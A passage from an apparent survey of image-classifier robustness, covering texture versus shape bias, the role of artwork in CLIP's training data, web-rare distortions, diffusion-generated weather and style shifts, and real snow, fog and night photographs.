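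The preference for texture doesn't come from the network's design. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is useless as a clue, the same ResNet-50 architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network needs to learn little about shapes to classify ImageNet. Their evidence includes BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that combine evidence from small patches without information about how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

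If dependence on local detail causes the failure on sketches, reducing that dependence should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. They added a small classifier that predicts the label from each small area of the picture separately, and trained the main network to classify the whole picture correctly while making the small classifier fail. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%, and to about 15% with additional image distortions in training.

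The corrected mistakes suggest that local detail is part of the problem. Plain AlexNet labelled a sketched stethoscope "hook" and a sketched Afghan hound "mop", and the modified network got both right. The method also raised accuracy on sketches from 54.0% to 62.6% in a much easier task, with seven classes and training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Still, a gain of one point on ImageNet-Sketch is very little if local detail is the main problem. The method may have been too weak, since it acted only on the network's first layer, and AlexNet was already the least texture-dependent of the four networks.

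### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the standard reading of the cue-conflict experiment. They make three criticisms of its design:

- The "texture" images carried more than texture. A texture made from chairs, for instance, also contains the colours of chairs and pieces of their outlines.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. CNNs pool evidence from all positions, so the texture had an unfair advantage.
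- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The point about backgrounds seems the most serious because it could explain the networks' answers even if the networks had no general preference for texture, while the point about icons could only explain why the figure for humans was so high.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories, mostly those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which gives tiles about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, so that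 fine detail disappears but strong edges remain. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names rather than icons.

The table gives the accuracy with each cue suppressed, as a percentage of the accuracy on the original pictures:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
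| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when images lost their fine texture, but barely a quarter when their local shapes were scrambled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. Better training removed much of this dependence without any change to the architecture, and CLIP's results were close to people's.

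The table's comparison between texture and local shape is uneven because the methods remove different amounts of each cue. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling 36 tiles leaves all of the texture but only 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter leaves 52% of the texture. A stronger filter would presumably have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more, although it would also have blurred the shapes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which may cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape.

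They also suppressed two cues at once, which avoids part of this problem. Networks did best when only shape remained, less well when only texture remained, and very badly when only colour remained. So ordinary CNNs can use shape, even if the exact balance between shape and texture is uncertain.

### Why forced choice and suppression can disagree

A forced choice measures which cue a classifier follows when two cues conflict, while suppression measures whether it can do without a cue. A simple model shows how these two properties can differ.

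Suppose a network adds up points for each class. A matching texture adds 3 points, a matching shape adds 2, and stray details never add more than 1 to a wrong class. In a cue-conflict test, an image of a cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat". The network classifies every such image by its texture, so its shape share is 0%. In a suppression test, which removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets at most 1. The network is right every time, so the test shows no reliance on texture. Both results describe this network correctly.

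The disagreement is also partly about the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they explicitly include pictures of many bottles side by side. Burgert and colleagues restrict it to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. The outline of a bottle's neck can therefore be part of a texture under the first definition and local shape under the second. Both groups hold that ordinary CNNs depend heavily on small-scale detail, but they disagree about whether that detail is mostly surface or mostly contour.

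This matters for sketches because a line drawing removes surface detail and colour but keeps many contours. If suppressing texture reduces ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% of its original value and suppressing colour reduces it by about 8%, losing both might leave roughly 73%, assuming that the losses combine independently. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 keeps only 39% of its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the filter removed only half of the texture, the photographs were easy for ResNet-50, and ImageNet-R has 200 classes instead of 16. But it suggests that something besides missing surface detail makes renditions hard to classify. One possible cause is that artists also change contours. A cartoon fox has a simplified outline, and a pencil line is not much like the edge of an object in a photograph.

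### What happens when CLIP learns only from photographs

Training on more data gave the first hints about missing examples. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on about 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures, roughly ten times the usual number. Its error rate on ImageNet-R was 62.8%, hardly better than the 63.9% with the usual training set. Training on a billion Instagram images cut the error rate of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has so much art that ImageNet-R may not have been a domain shift for this model.

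The same doubt applies to CLIP, whose training images also come from the web. In an earlier study, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images and found that CLIP still did well on renditions. This is weaker evidence of robustness to style than it seemed, because a model can benefit from training on other sketches even if it never saw a near-copy of the one it is tested on.

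Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove all art from the training data. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and reduced it to 200 million by dropping near-duplicates. Then they labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine-grained texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. A tattoo with a clearly visible arm around it was ambiguous. When two more people labelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

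With 13,000 of these labels they trained programs to sort the rest. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there, which meant discarding most images. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. Nearly two thirds of the collection fell into neither. They estimate that renditions make up between 7.9% and 13.9% of the collection, compared with 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet. The data from the earlier study still contained around 11 million renditions, which explains why removing near-copies had so little effect.

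The test sets also needed cleaning. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous, so a model could classify some images correctly without recognising any art. The researchers used the same sorting programs to make cleaned versions.

They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on sets of equal size, about 57 million images each. The table shows average top-1 accuracy on the cleaned tests. The renditions column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, a collection that includes paintings, clip art and quick doodles.

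| Training set | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the training photographs with art more than doubled accuracy on art and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Since the training set stayed the same size, the improvement must come from the kind of images in it. On most of the rendition sets, models trained only on photographs (LAION-Natural) were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random samples. This held at every training set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images.

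Effective robustness follows the same pattern. On new photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on the whole collection. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they were much less robust, and close to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on LAION-Rendition were far more robust than both on these two sets.

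One weakness of this experiment is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appear in each set. If foxes are more common in cartoons than in photographs, adding cartoons also adds training examples of foxes. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because extra examples of the tested objects should also have raised accuracy on photographs, and they didn't. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous pictures, which may be especially useful for connecting photographs with art. The mixed sets lack them too, so this affects only the comparison with the random sample. Finally, the original CLIP learned from 400 million images, and a model trained on that many photographs alone might do better. The ratio stayed steady between 4 million and 57 million images, which gives little reason to expect that but doesn't rule it out.

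The models learned something about art from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of classes. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on art. But a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than a much larger number of additional photographs.

So most of CLIP's reported robustness to style comes from having seen art in training. CLIP is still useful for sorting a museum's paintings, but its ImageNet-Sketch score is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of picture. This caution applies even more to the vision-language models of 2026, whose training data surely includes huge numbers of drawings and paintings. For them, a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch is closer to ordinary test accuracy than to a measure of robustness.

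### Distortions that are rare on the web

If familiarity explained everything, models trained on web images should do no better than older classifiers on pictures that are new to both. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built a test that comes close to checking this. They took ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories and applied six distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
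- Vertical lines redraws the picture with short coloured strokes that follow its local contours.
- Glitched displaces strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

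Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C's distortions are rarer on the web than the blur, noise and simulated weather of ImageNet-C. They easily found LAION images that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. Web-trained models also do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, based on CLIP's internal features. The models' lower performance is weak evidence of novelty, since a familiar distortion can also be hard, but the measured distance is more direct evidence. Similar pictures may still exist among the billions of images on the web.

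Nineteen people took part in a laboratory version of the test, with 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five strengths:

| | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | All six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
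| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| EVA (largest version) | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Average person | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.2 |

EVA, a very large image classifier, beat the best person overall, while ResNet-50 was far behind everyone. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, did better than the average person, and current models are probably well ahead of them. Familiarity with the distortions is unlikely to explain such large gaps, so something about newer models helps with unfamiliar pictures.

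It is hard to say why EVA does better than ResNet-50, because the two differ in several ways. EVA is bigger and learned from far more images. It was also trained partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, which is good preparation for recognizing objects partly covered by stickers. Training procedure and architecture matter even without web data, since an EfficientNet trained only on ImageNet scored 33.2%, well above ResNet-50.

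EVA's lead over people comes almost entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers, which leave parts of the photograph visible. The mosaic, the vertical lines and the glitches are more like an artistic style, because they change the texture and contours everywhere. EVA was ten points ahead of the average person on the vertical lines and about level on the mosaic and the glitches, but the best person scored higher than EVA on all three. So web-scale models are not consistently better than people at recognising objects in a strange style.

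Models also seem to classify images differently from people. Li and colleagues measured whether the two misclassify the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and most values were between 0.15 and 0.45. The stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models still identify the object from bits of visible background.

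Li and colleagues took a large CLIP-based classifier that averaged 57% accuracy on the six distortions and trained it on other photographs with the same distortions. Its average rose to about 88%. The distorted pictures therefore contain enough information to classify most of them correctly, and about 30 points of this model's errors came from a lack of training on such pictures.

### How far each explanation goes

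The texture and missing-examples explanations are compatible, because gaps in the training data affect what a network learns. A network trained only on photographs can do well by relying on texture, or on local detail more generally, so training does little to make it learn features that would also work on drawings. The stylised training of Geirhos and colleagues fits this, since changing the training images changed which cue the network relied on.

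The LAION experiment shows that renditions in the training data matter a great deal, but not whether they matter because they are art or because they lack detailed texture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to decide what counts as a rendition, so when they removed the renditions, they also removed the pictures that would have taught the model to recognise objects without detailed texture.

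Changing the textures in the training pictures without adding any art is a better way to separate the effect of texture reliance from the effect of having no art in the training set. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix does roughly this. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, and that gain can't come from examples of art because the network still had none. The gap between renditions and photographs was originally 56 points, so weaker reliance on texture can be shown to close only a fairly small part of it. Adding actual renditions helped CLIP much more, but the two experiments used different models and tests, so the gains are only loosely comparable.

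Missing training examples thus better explain the size of the failure and the difference between ResNet-50 and CLIP, but they don't explain which unfamiliar pictures will be hard. That depends on which cues the network uses and which of them the new style destroys. The evidence now suggests that the network relies on several kinds of local detail, including contours, rather than on surface texture alone.

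## Snow, night and painting styles made by image generators

Image generators seem to offer more realistic snow than artificial flakes, without the other differences found in real snowy photographs. A diffusion model was trained on enough images of snowy dogs to draw a convincing one, so it should be able to redraw a sunlit dog as the same dog in snowfall. Between 2023 and 2025, three groups of researchers tested ImageNet classifiers this way. Their edits are not adversarial, so the results are average-case accuracies. The main difficulty is keeping the generator from changing the dog as well.

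### Photographs edited with a written prompt

Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, edited photographs from ImageNet's validation set with prompts such as "a hen in the snow". They used null-text inversion, an editing method that relies on Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that generates pictures from text. The method first runs the generating process backwards to estimate the starting noise that would have produced the photograph. Regenerating from that noise with the description "a hen" gives a picture close to the photograph but not identical. At every step, the generator combines a noise estimate that uses the description with one that uses an empty prompt. The method adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt until the regenerated picture matches the photograph. It then changes the description to "a hen in the snow"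 and generates the picture again.

The prompts cover five kinds of change. Weather prompts put the object in snow, fog or rain (or, for animals, on ice). Drawing prompts ask for a watercolour, various sketches, or the style of Monet or of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The rest change colour, texture or surroundings, and some put the object on the moon. No prompt asks for darkness. The test used 1,000 photographs, each edited once for each kind of change with a randomly chosen suitable prompt. These are the top-1 accuracies in percent for six of the 24 models:

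| Model | Original | Weather | Drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 55.6 | 40.3 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 48.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 50.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.1 | 69.3 | 50.8 |
| Swin-B v2 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 47.7 |

All 24 models lost between 12 and 17 points on weather and between 25 and 36 on drawings. AlexNet, from 2012, and Swin-B v2, from a decade later, both lost about 15 points on weather. Better classifiers didn't lose noticeably less than weaker ones, so they kept most of their lead on the edited pictures.

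Mofayezi and Medghalchi conclude that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The table supports this only weakly. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, beats the transformer Swin-B v2 on both kinds of edit, but the transformer ViT-B/16 beats the convolutional ResNeXt-50 on both, although their accuracies on the original photographs are practically equal. Each figure also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, because the test used 1,000 images.

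A bigger problem is that Mofayezi and Medghalchi did not check, by hand or with an automatic filter, whether the edited pictures still showed the right object. They say that the editor leaves a picture undamaged when it can't carry out a prompt. If an edit turned a hen into something else, the test would count any sensible answer as an error, which would make the drop in accuracy too large. Edits that did nothing would make the drop too small, because the test would count ordinary photographs as snowy ones. Some of the drop may also come from the editor itself, since the edited pictures were compared with the original photographs rather than with photographs that had passed through the editor unchanged.

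Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided the first problem in *ImageNet-E* by editing only the background. They used a diffusion model to make the surroundings of animals more complex, and put the original animal back into the picture at every step. Accuracy fell by 9.23 points on average. This procedure guarantees that the animal stays intact, but it can't put snowflakes in front of the animal or repaint it in oils.

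### The plate in the grass

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Dataset Interfaces* of how badly a test on generated images can mislead. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labelled only 2% of the resulting pictures correctly. When they generated plates in the grass by a different method, which imitates the plates in ImageNet, accuracy was 75%, compared with 90% on plates generated the same way without the grass.

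The explanation is that ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's are almost always empty, even when the prompt is simply "a photo of a plate". Vendrow and colleagues tested this by generating empty plates with the imitation method, and accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results again suggested that the missing food was the cause.

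Grass therefore lowers this classifier's accuracy by about 15 points, and empty plates lower it by about 84. Anyone who used only the plain prompt, and knew that the classifier normally gets 90% of plates right, would have attributed an 88-point drop to the grass. The emptiness is a confounding shift, and it matters only because it changes the classifier's answers. A slightly different shade of china probably would not have changed them.

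One safeguard is to test unshifted pictures from the same generator. Plain-prompt pictures of plates had low accuracy whatever the surroundings, so this comparison would have shown that grass didn't cause the low accuracy. It still couldn't have measured the effect of grass, because the accuracy of a classifier that fails on nearly every plate can hardly fall further. Real pictures from the web don't solve the problem either, since a Bing search for plates with utensils also returned mostly empty plates.

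The 6% is still a real weakness, since an empty plate is a plate, but the experiment was meant to measure a different weakness.

### Class tokens and 23 shifts

The imitation method uses textual inversion. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Textual inversion adds an invented word and adjusts only that word's list, leaving the generator's weights fixed. It searches for the list with which the generator, prompted with "a photo of a" followed by the new word, best estimates the noise added to real pictures of the class.

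Vendrow and colleagues learned one such word, or class token, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and called the result ImageNet\*. The token for "plate" represents plates as they appear in ImageNet, usually with food, and can be used in ordinary prompts such as "a photo of a … at night".

They used CLIP to discard failed pictures, keeping only those similar enough to both the text "a photo of a plate" and a text describing the shift. They set the first threshold so that 80% of real validation images would pass, and the second by looking at samples. Of the unshifted pictures, 92.6% passed both checks, compared with 73.2% for snow, 67.2% for oil paintings, 61.1% for night, 59.3% for fog and 48.3% for rain. Paid workers then judged samples of five shifts, including snow, night and sketches. They recognised the intended shift and the intended object more often in ImageNet\* pictures than in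 Bing results, and more often still after filtering.

Filtering the pictures with CLIP can make a test understate the loss of accuracy. CLIP is likely to reject pictures in which darkness or snow makes the object hard to see, and these may be the pictures on which other classifiers would have failed. Without filtering, the test can exaggerate the loss.

Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet\* to test many models on 23 shifts. For each shift, they compared every model's accuracy on the shifted pictures with its accuracy on unshifted pictures made with the same tokens, and recorded the average drop and the slope of the best-fit line. A slope of 1 means that gains in accuracy on unshifted pictures carry over fully to shifted ones. If the slope is 0.5, a model that is ten percentage points better on unshifted pictures is, on average, only five points better on shifted ones.

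Shifts in lighting, such as dusk and studio lighting, had lower slopes than shifts in background, with colour changes in between. For example, "in the water" and "studio lighting" caused similar average drops in accuracy, but models with higher ordinary accuracy gained more in the water than under studio lighting. Better ImageNet classifiers are therefore a less promising solution for unusual lighting than for unusual backgrounds. Pencil sketches and embroidery lay far from all the other shifts, so the lines for weather or lighting are a poor guide to styles.

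### Snow by degrees

A prompt either asks for snow or doesn't, but snow can be anything from a few flakes to a blizzard. Olaf Dünkel and colleagues built *CNS-Bench* to vary the strength of a shift while keeping the rest of the picture roughly the same. They did this with sliders made from LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of numbers that one adds to the weights of a large model to change its behaviour. In this case, training adjusts the adapter so that the generator, given only the token for "hen", behaves more as if the prompt had been "hen in heavy snow". If θ stands for the generator's original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter, the weights at strength s are

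θ(s) = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

At s = 0 the generator produces its usual hen, and a larger s adds more snow. Dünkel and colleagues used the same starting noise for each strength and switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the picture's layout forms. The resulting six pictures, from s = 0 to s = 2.5, show much the same hen in deepening snow. They trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, including cartoon, painting, pencil sketch and tattoo, and the other six are kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm), so none covers night.

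The scale has no natural unit. In a study by Dünkel and colleagues, people said they could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at s = 1 and in 84% at s = 2.5. An average over all strengths therefore includes many pictures with hardly any visible shift.

Strong sliders often destroy the object. In a trial with snow and cartoon style, Dünkel and colleagues started from 2,966 unshifted pictures that showed the right class. Automatic checks accepted the easy cases among the shifted versions, and two people labelled each of the others. The class was still clear in 2,740 pictures at s = 1.5 but in only 2,110 at s = 2.5, so 29% of the pictures at the highest strength were no longer fair tests. Mofayezi and Medghalchi used another editor, so their share may be quite different, but the figure shows how inaccurate an unfiltered result could be.

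The filter in *CNS-Bench* combines four scores. Two measure how well the picture matches a text, one naming the class alone and the other naming the class with the shift. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using the internal features of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels or captions. The filter discards a picture if at least two scores are too low. On the labelled pictures, it caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text matching caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%, so comparing pictures with their unshifted versions keeps many difficult but valid ones. People who checked 300 pictures from the finished benchmark found that 3 showed the wrong thing.

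Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures and kept 192,168, because they used a series only if all six pictures in it were valid. They then tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all 14 shifts:

| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
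| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP (large ViT) | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

CLIP starts six points behind ConvNeXt-B and finishes three points ahead. Its training on web images probably explains much of this change, but the comparison also favours CLIP because the pictures were selected partly using a version of CLIP.

### The distance to the first error

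Graded shifts make it possible to ask how much snow it takes to make a classifier fail on a particular picture. If X(s) is the picture at strength s, y its correct label and f the classifier, the failure point is

s\* = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ y}.

This resembles the smallest adversarial perturbation, the smallest r for which f(x + r) ≠ y. Both measure how much a picture must change before the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker looks for r in every direction in the space of possible images, whereas the slider follows one path. The class, the shift and the starting noise fix that path before any classifier is run on the picture.

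The attacker's distance is never longer than the distance to the failure point if both are measured in the same way. The difference between the picture at the failure point and the original picture, X(s\*) − X(0), is itself a change that causes an error, so an attacker could choose it, or a smaller one if one exists. A high failure point doesn't show that no errors are nearby. The classifier might still recognise a hen at s = 2.5 but misclassify it at s = 1 with differently placed flakes, and an attacker could use the same generator to look for such placements.

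Dünkel and colleagues tested only six strengths, so the true failure point may lie somewhat below the measured one. A classifier may also recover at a higher strength after its first error. If recoveries are rare, each drop in accuracy roughly equals the share of pictures that first fail at that strength. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 89% to 85% at s = 1.5, 80% at s = 2 and 72% at s = 2.5, so about 4%, 5% and 8% of the pictures first fail at those strengths.

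These averages don't show that the shifts differ clearly in when failures occur. Under snow, failures accumulate gradually as the flakes cover more of the object. Under cartoon style, most failures occur around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, and classifiers switch to that label once a picture looks enough like a cartoon. If so, some of these failures are fairly mild. Labeling a drawing of a hen "comic book" misidentifies the object but describes how the picture looks, and ImageNet's single-label scoring gives no credit for that.

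The ranking of the models also changes with strength under painting style, though not under cartoon style. Under painting style, ViT loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low strengths and more at high ones. DeiT3's failures increase gradually, while ConvNeXt's jump at s = 1.5. Someone who tests classifiers at a single strength could therefore choose the wrong one for paintings with stronger stylisation.

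It's also hard to say which architecture is best overall. In the tests by Dünkel and colleagues, DeiT3-B's loss of accuracy was on average 0.61 times AlexNet's, compared with 0.69 for ConvNeXt-B, 0.79 for ResNet-152 and 0.93 for ViT-B/16. DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained, yet their scores differ more than those of DeiT3-B and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. When Dünkel and colleagues used a fitted line to correct for ordinary accuracy, ConvNeXt did better than DeiT3. Training evidently matters at least as much as the choice between convolutions and transformers, and Mofayezi and Medghalchi's contrary conclusion seems to result from which models they happened to compare.

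Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of their generated images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on the real renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ordinary accuracy fell by two points. This is evidence that the generated styles resemble real art, but not necessarily that the generated weather is realistic.

### Real snow, fog and darkness

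The real photographs most comparable to the generated weather come from *OOD-CV* (2021), a test set of ten kinds of object, mostly vehicles and furniture. Its pictures came from web searches for each object together with words for an unusual feature, and those with more than one unusual feature were removed by hand. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and then on ordinary photographs of the ten objects, was tested on pictures cropped to the object. Its accuracy was 85.2% on ordinary photographs and 69.2% in unusual weather, a larger drop than for unusual shape, pose, texture or surroundings.

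*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the set to 1,282 objects in unusual weather. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 71.5%, and this time unusual surroundings, texture and shape each lowered it more than weather did. The ranking of shifts evidently depends on which photographs the collectors happened to find. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers.

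To compare real and generated weather, Dünkel and colleagues made sliders for the ten objects and trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary *OOD-CV* photographs. The real weather photographs are labelled only "weather", so the researchers used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog. The classifier was right on 70.3% of 273 real snow photographs, 66.2% of 74 rain photographs and 62.5% of 24 fog photographs. With so few fog photographs, chance could easily move that last figure by ten points. On generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at s = 2, with the largest drop for fog. At s = 3, the highest strength, it was still higher than on the real weather photographs.

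Kattakinda and Feizi (2021), in *FOCUS*, tested ImageNet classifiers without further training. They searched the web for ten objects, such as cars, dogs and ships, in various settings, and paid workers to label the time of day, weather and location. This produced about 21,000 photographs. An answer counts as correct if it falls in the right broad category, so any breed is correct for a photograph of a dog. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in points, from common to uncommon settings. Uncommon weather means rain, snow or fog.

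| Model | Night | Uncommon weather | Uncommon location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

The weather figures partly reflect location. About half of the bad-weather photographs also show the object in an uncommon place, compared with about a quarter of the others. If ResNet-50 loses 20 points on objects in uncommon places, this imbalance could account for about 5 of the 23 points it loses in bad weather.

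The figures for night are harder to interpret. For some objects, classifiers seemed to do better at night than by day. Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that bad weather lowers the daytime average, since it occurs mostly in daytime photographs. But only about 5% of the photographs not counted as night have bad weather, which would lower their average by roughly one point. Chance may be a better explanation, since most of the animals have only 45 to 72 night photographs each. The overall figure is also confounded by the mix of objects. Cars, ships and planes make up about 60% of the night photographs but less than 30% of the whole set, so comparing night with day partly means comparing vehicles with animals.

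*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021) also tested real night photographs and found a much larger loss. A ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 daytime photographs of each of ten objects was 80.4% accurate by day and 48.3% accurate at night. Training probably explains part of the difference between this 32-point loss and the 9-point loss for ResNet-50, because 10,000 daytime photographs are much less varied than ImageNet, which contains at least some night scenes. The night photographs may also be darker, since some came from ExDark, a collection of low-light images, whereas a web search for "car at night" tends to find pictures that somebody thought worth posting.

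ExDark may introduce another confounding shift, because day and night photographs from different collections can differ in more than light. Two further experiments in the same study suggest that light itself matters a lot. In one, the researchers rendered three-dimensional models of objects under lamps of varying brightness and colour, so that only the light changed. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell quickly as the light moved away from that used in training. In the other, they gave the ResNet-18 a first layer that converts each photograph into a map of edges, scaled so that overall brightness has little effect. Accuracy by day rose by only one point, but accuracy at night rose from 48.3% to 59.7%, which recovered about a third of the loss between day and night.

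### Why real photographs gave larger drops

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on real weather mainly to confounding shifts. In the *OOD-CV* weather photographs, some objects are only partly visible, and image size, noise and quality vary. Manual filtering can remove large confounding shifts, such as a snowy car that is also upside down, but it can't remove every smaller one.

Such oddities could matter more than one would expect. Zhao and colleagues found that unusual weather alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.4 points, and an unusual pose alone lowered it by 7.8. Accuracy with both was 51.4%, but it would have been 63.7% if the two losses had added up. A small, unnoticed change of viewpoint could therefore make real snow look considerably more harmful than it is.

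Confounding shifts in the real photographs probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Accuracy on the generated pictures was about 95% even with little or no visible weather, while similar classifiers score about 84% or 85% on ordinary real photographs of the same objects. So around ten points of the gap are probably unrelated to weather. Generators tend to draw typical, clearly visible examples, and the filter removes many of the others. The sliders also preserve the picture's layout, so generated snow is less likely than real snow to cover half the object. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from milder weather, because there is no agreed way to match slider strength to snow depth.

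Generated pictures are therefore better for comparing strengths of the same shift than for predicting a classifier's accuracy in a real snowstorm.

Another approach is to control the light and use a real camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) displayed 2,000 existing pictures on a screen and photographed them under different lighting and camera settings, producing 202,000 images. Each picture was photographed under every setting, so its bright and dark versions show the same object and background. Some settings were so extreme that essential features of the object disappeared. A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), replaced the screen with printed banners and increased the lighting options from two to six.

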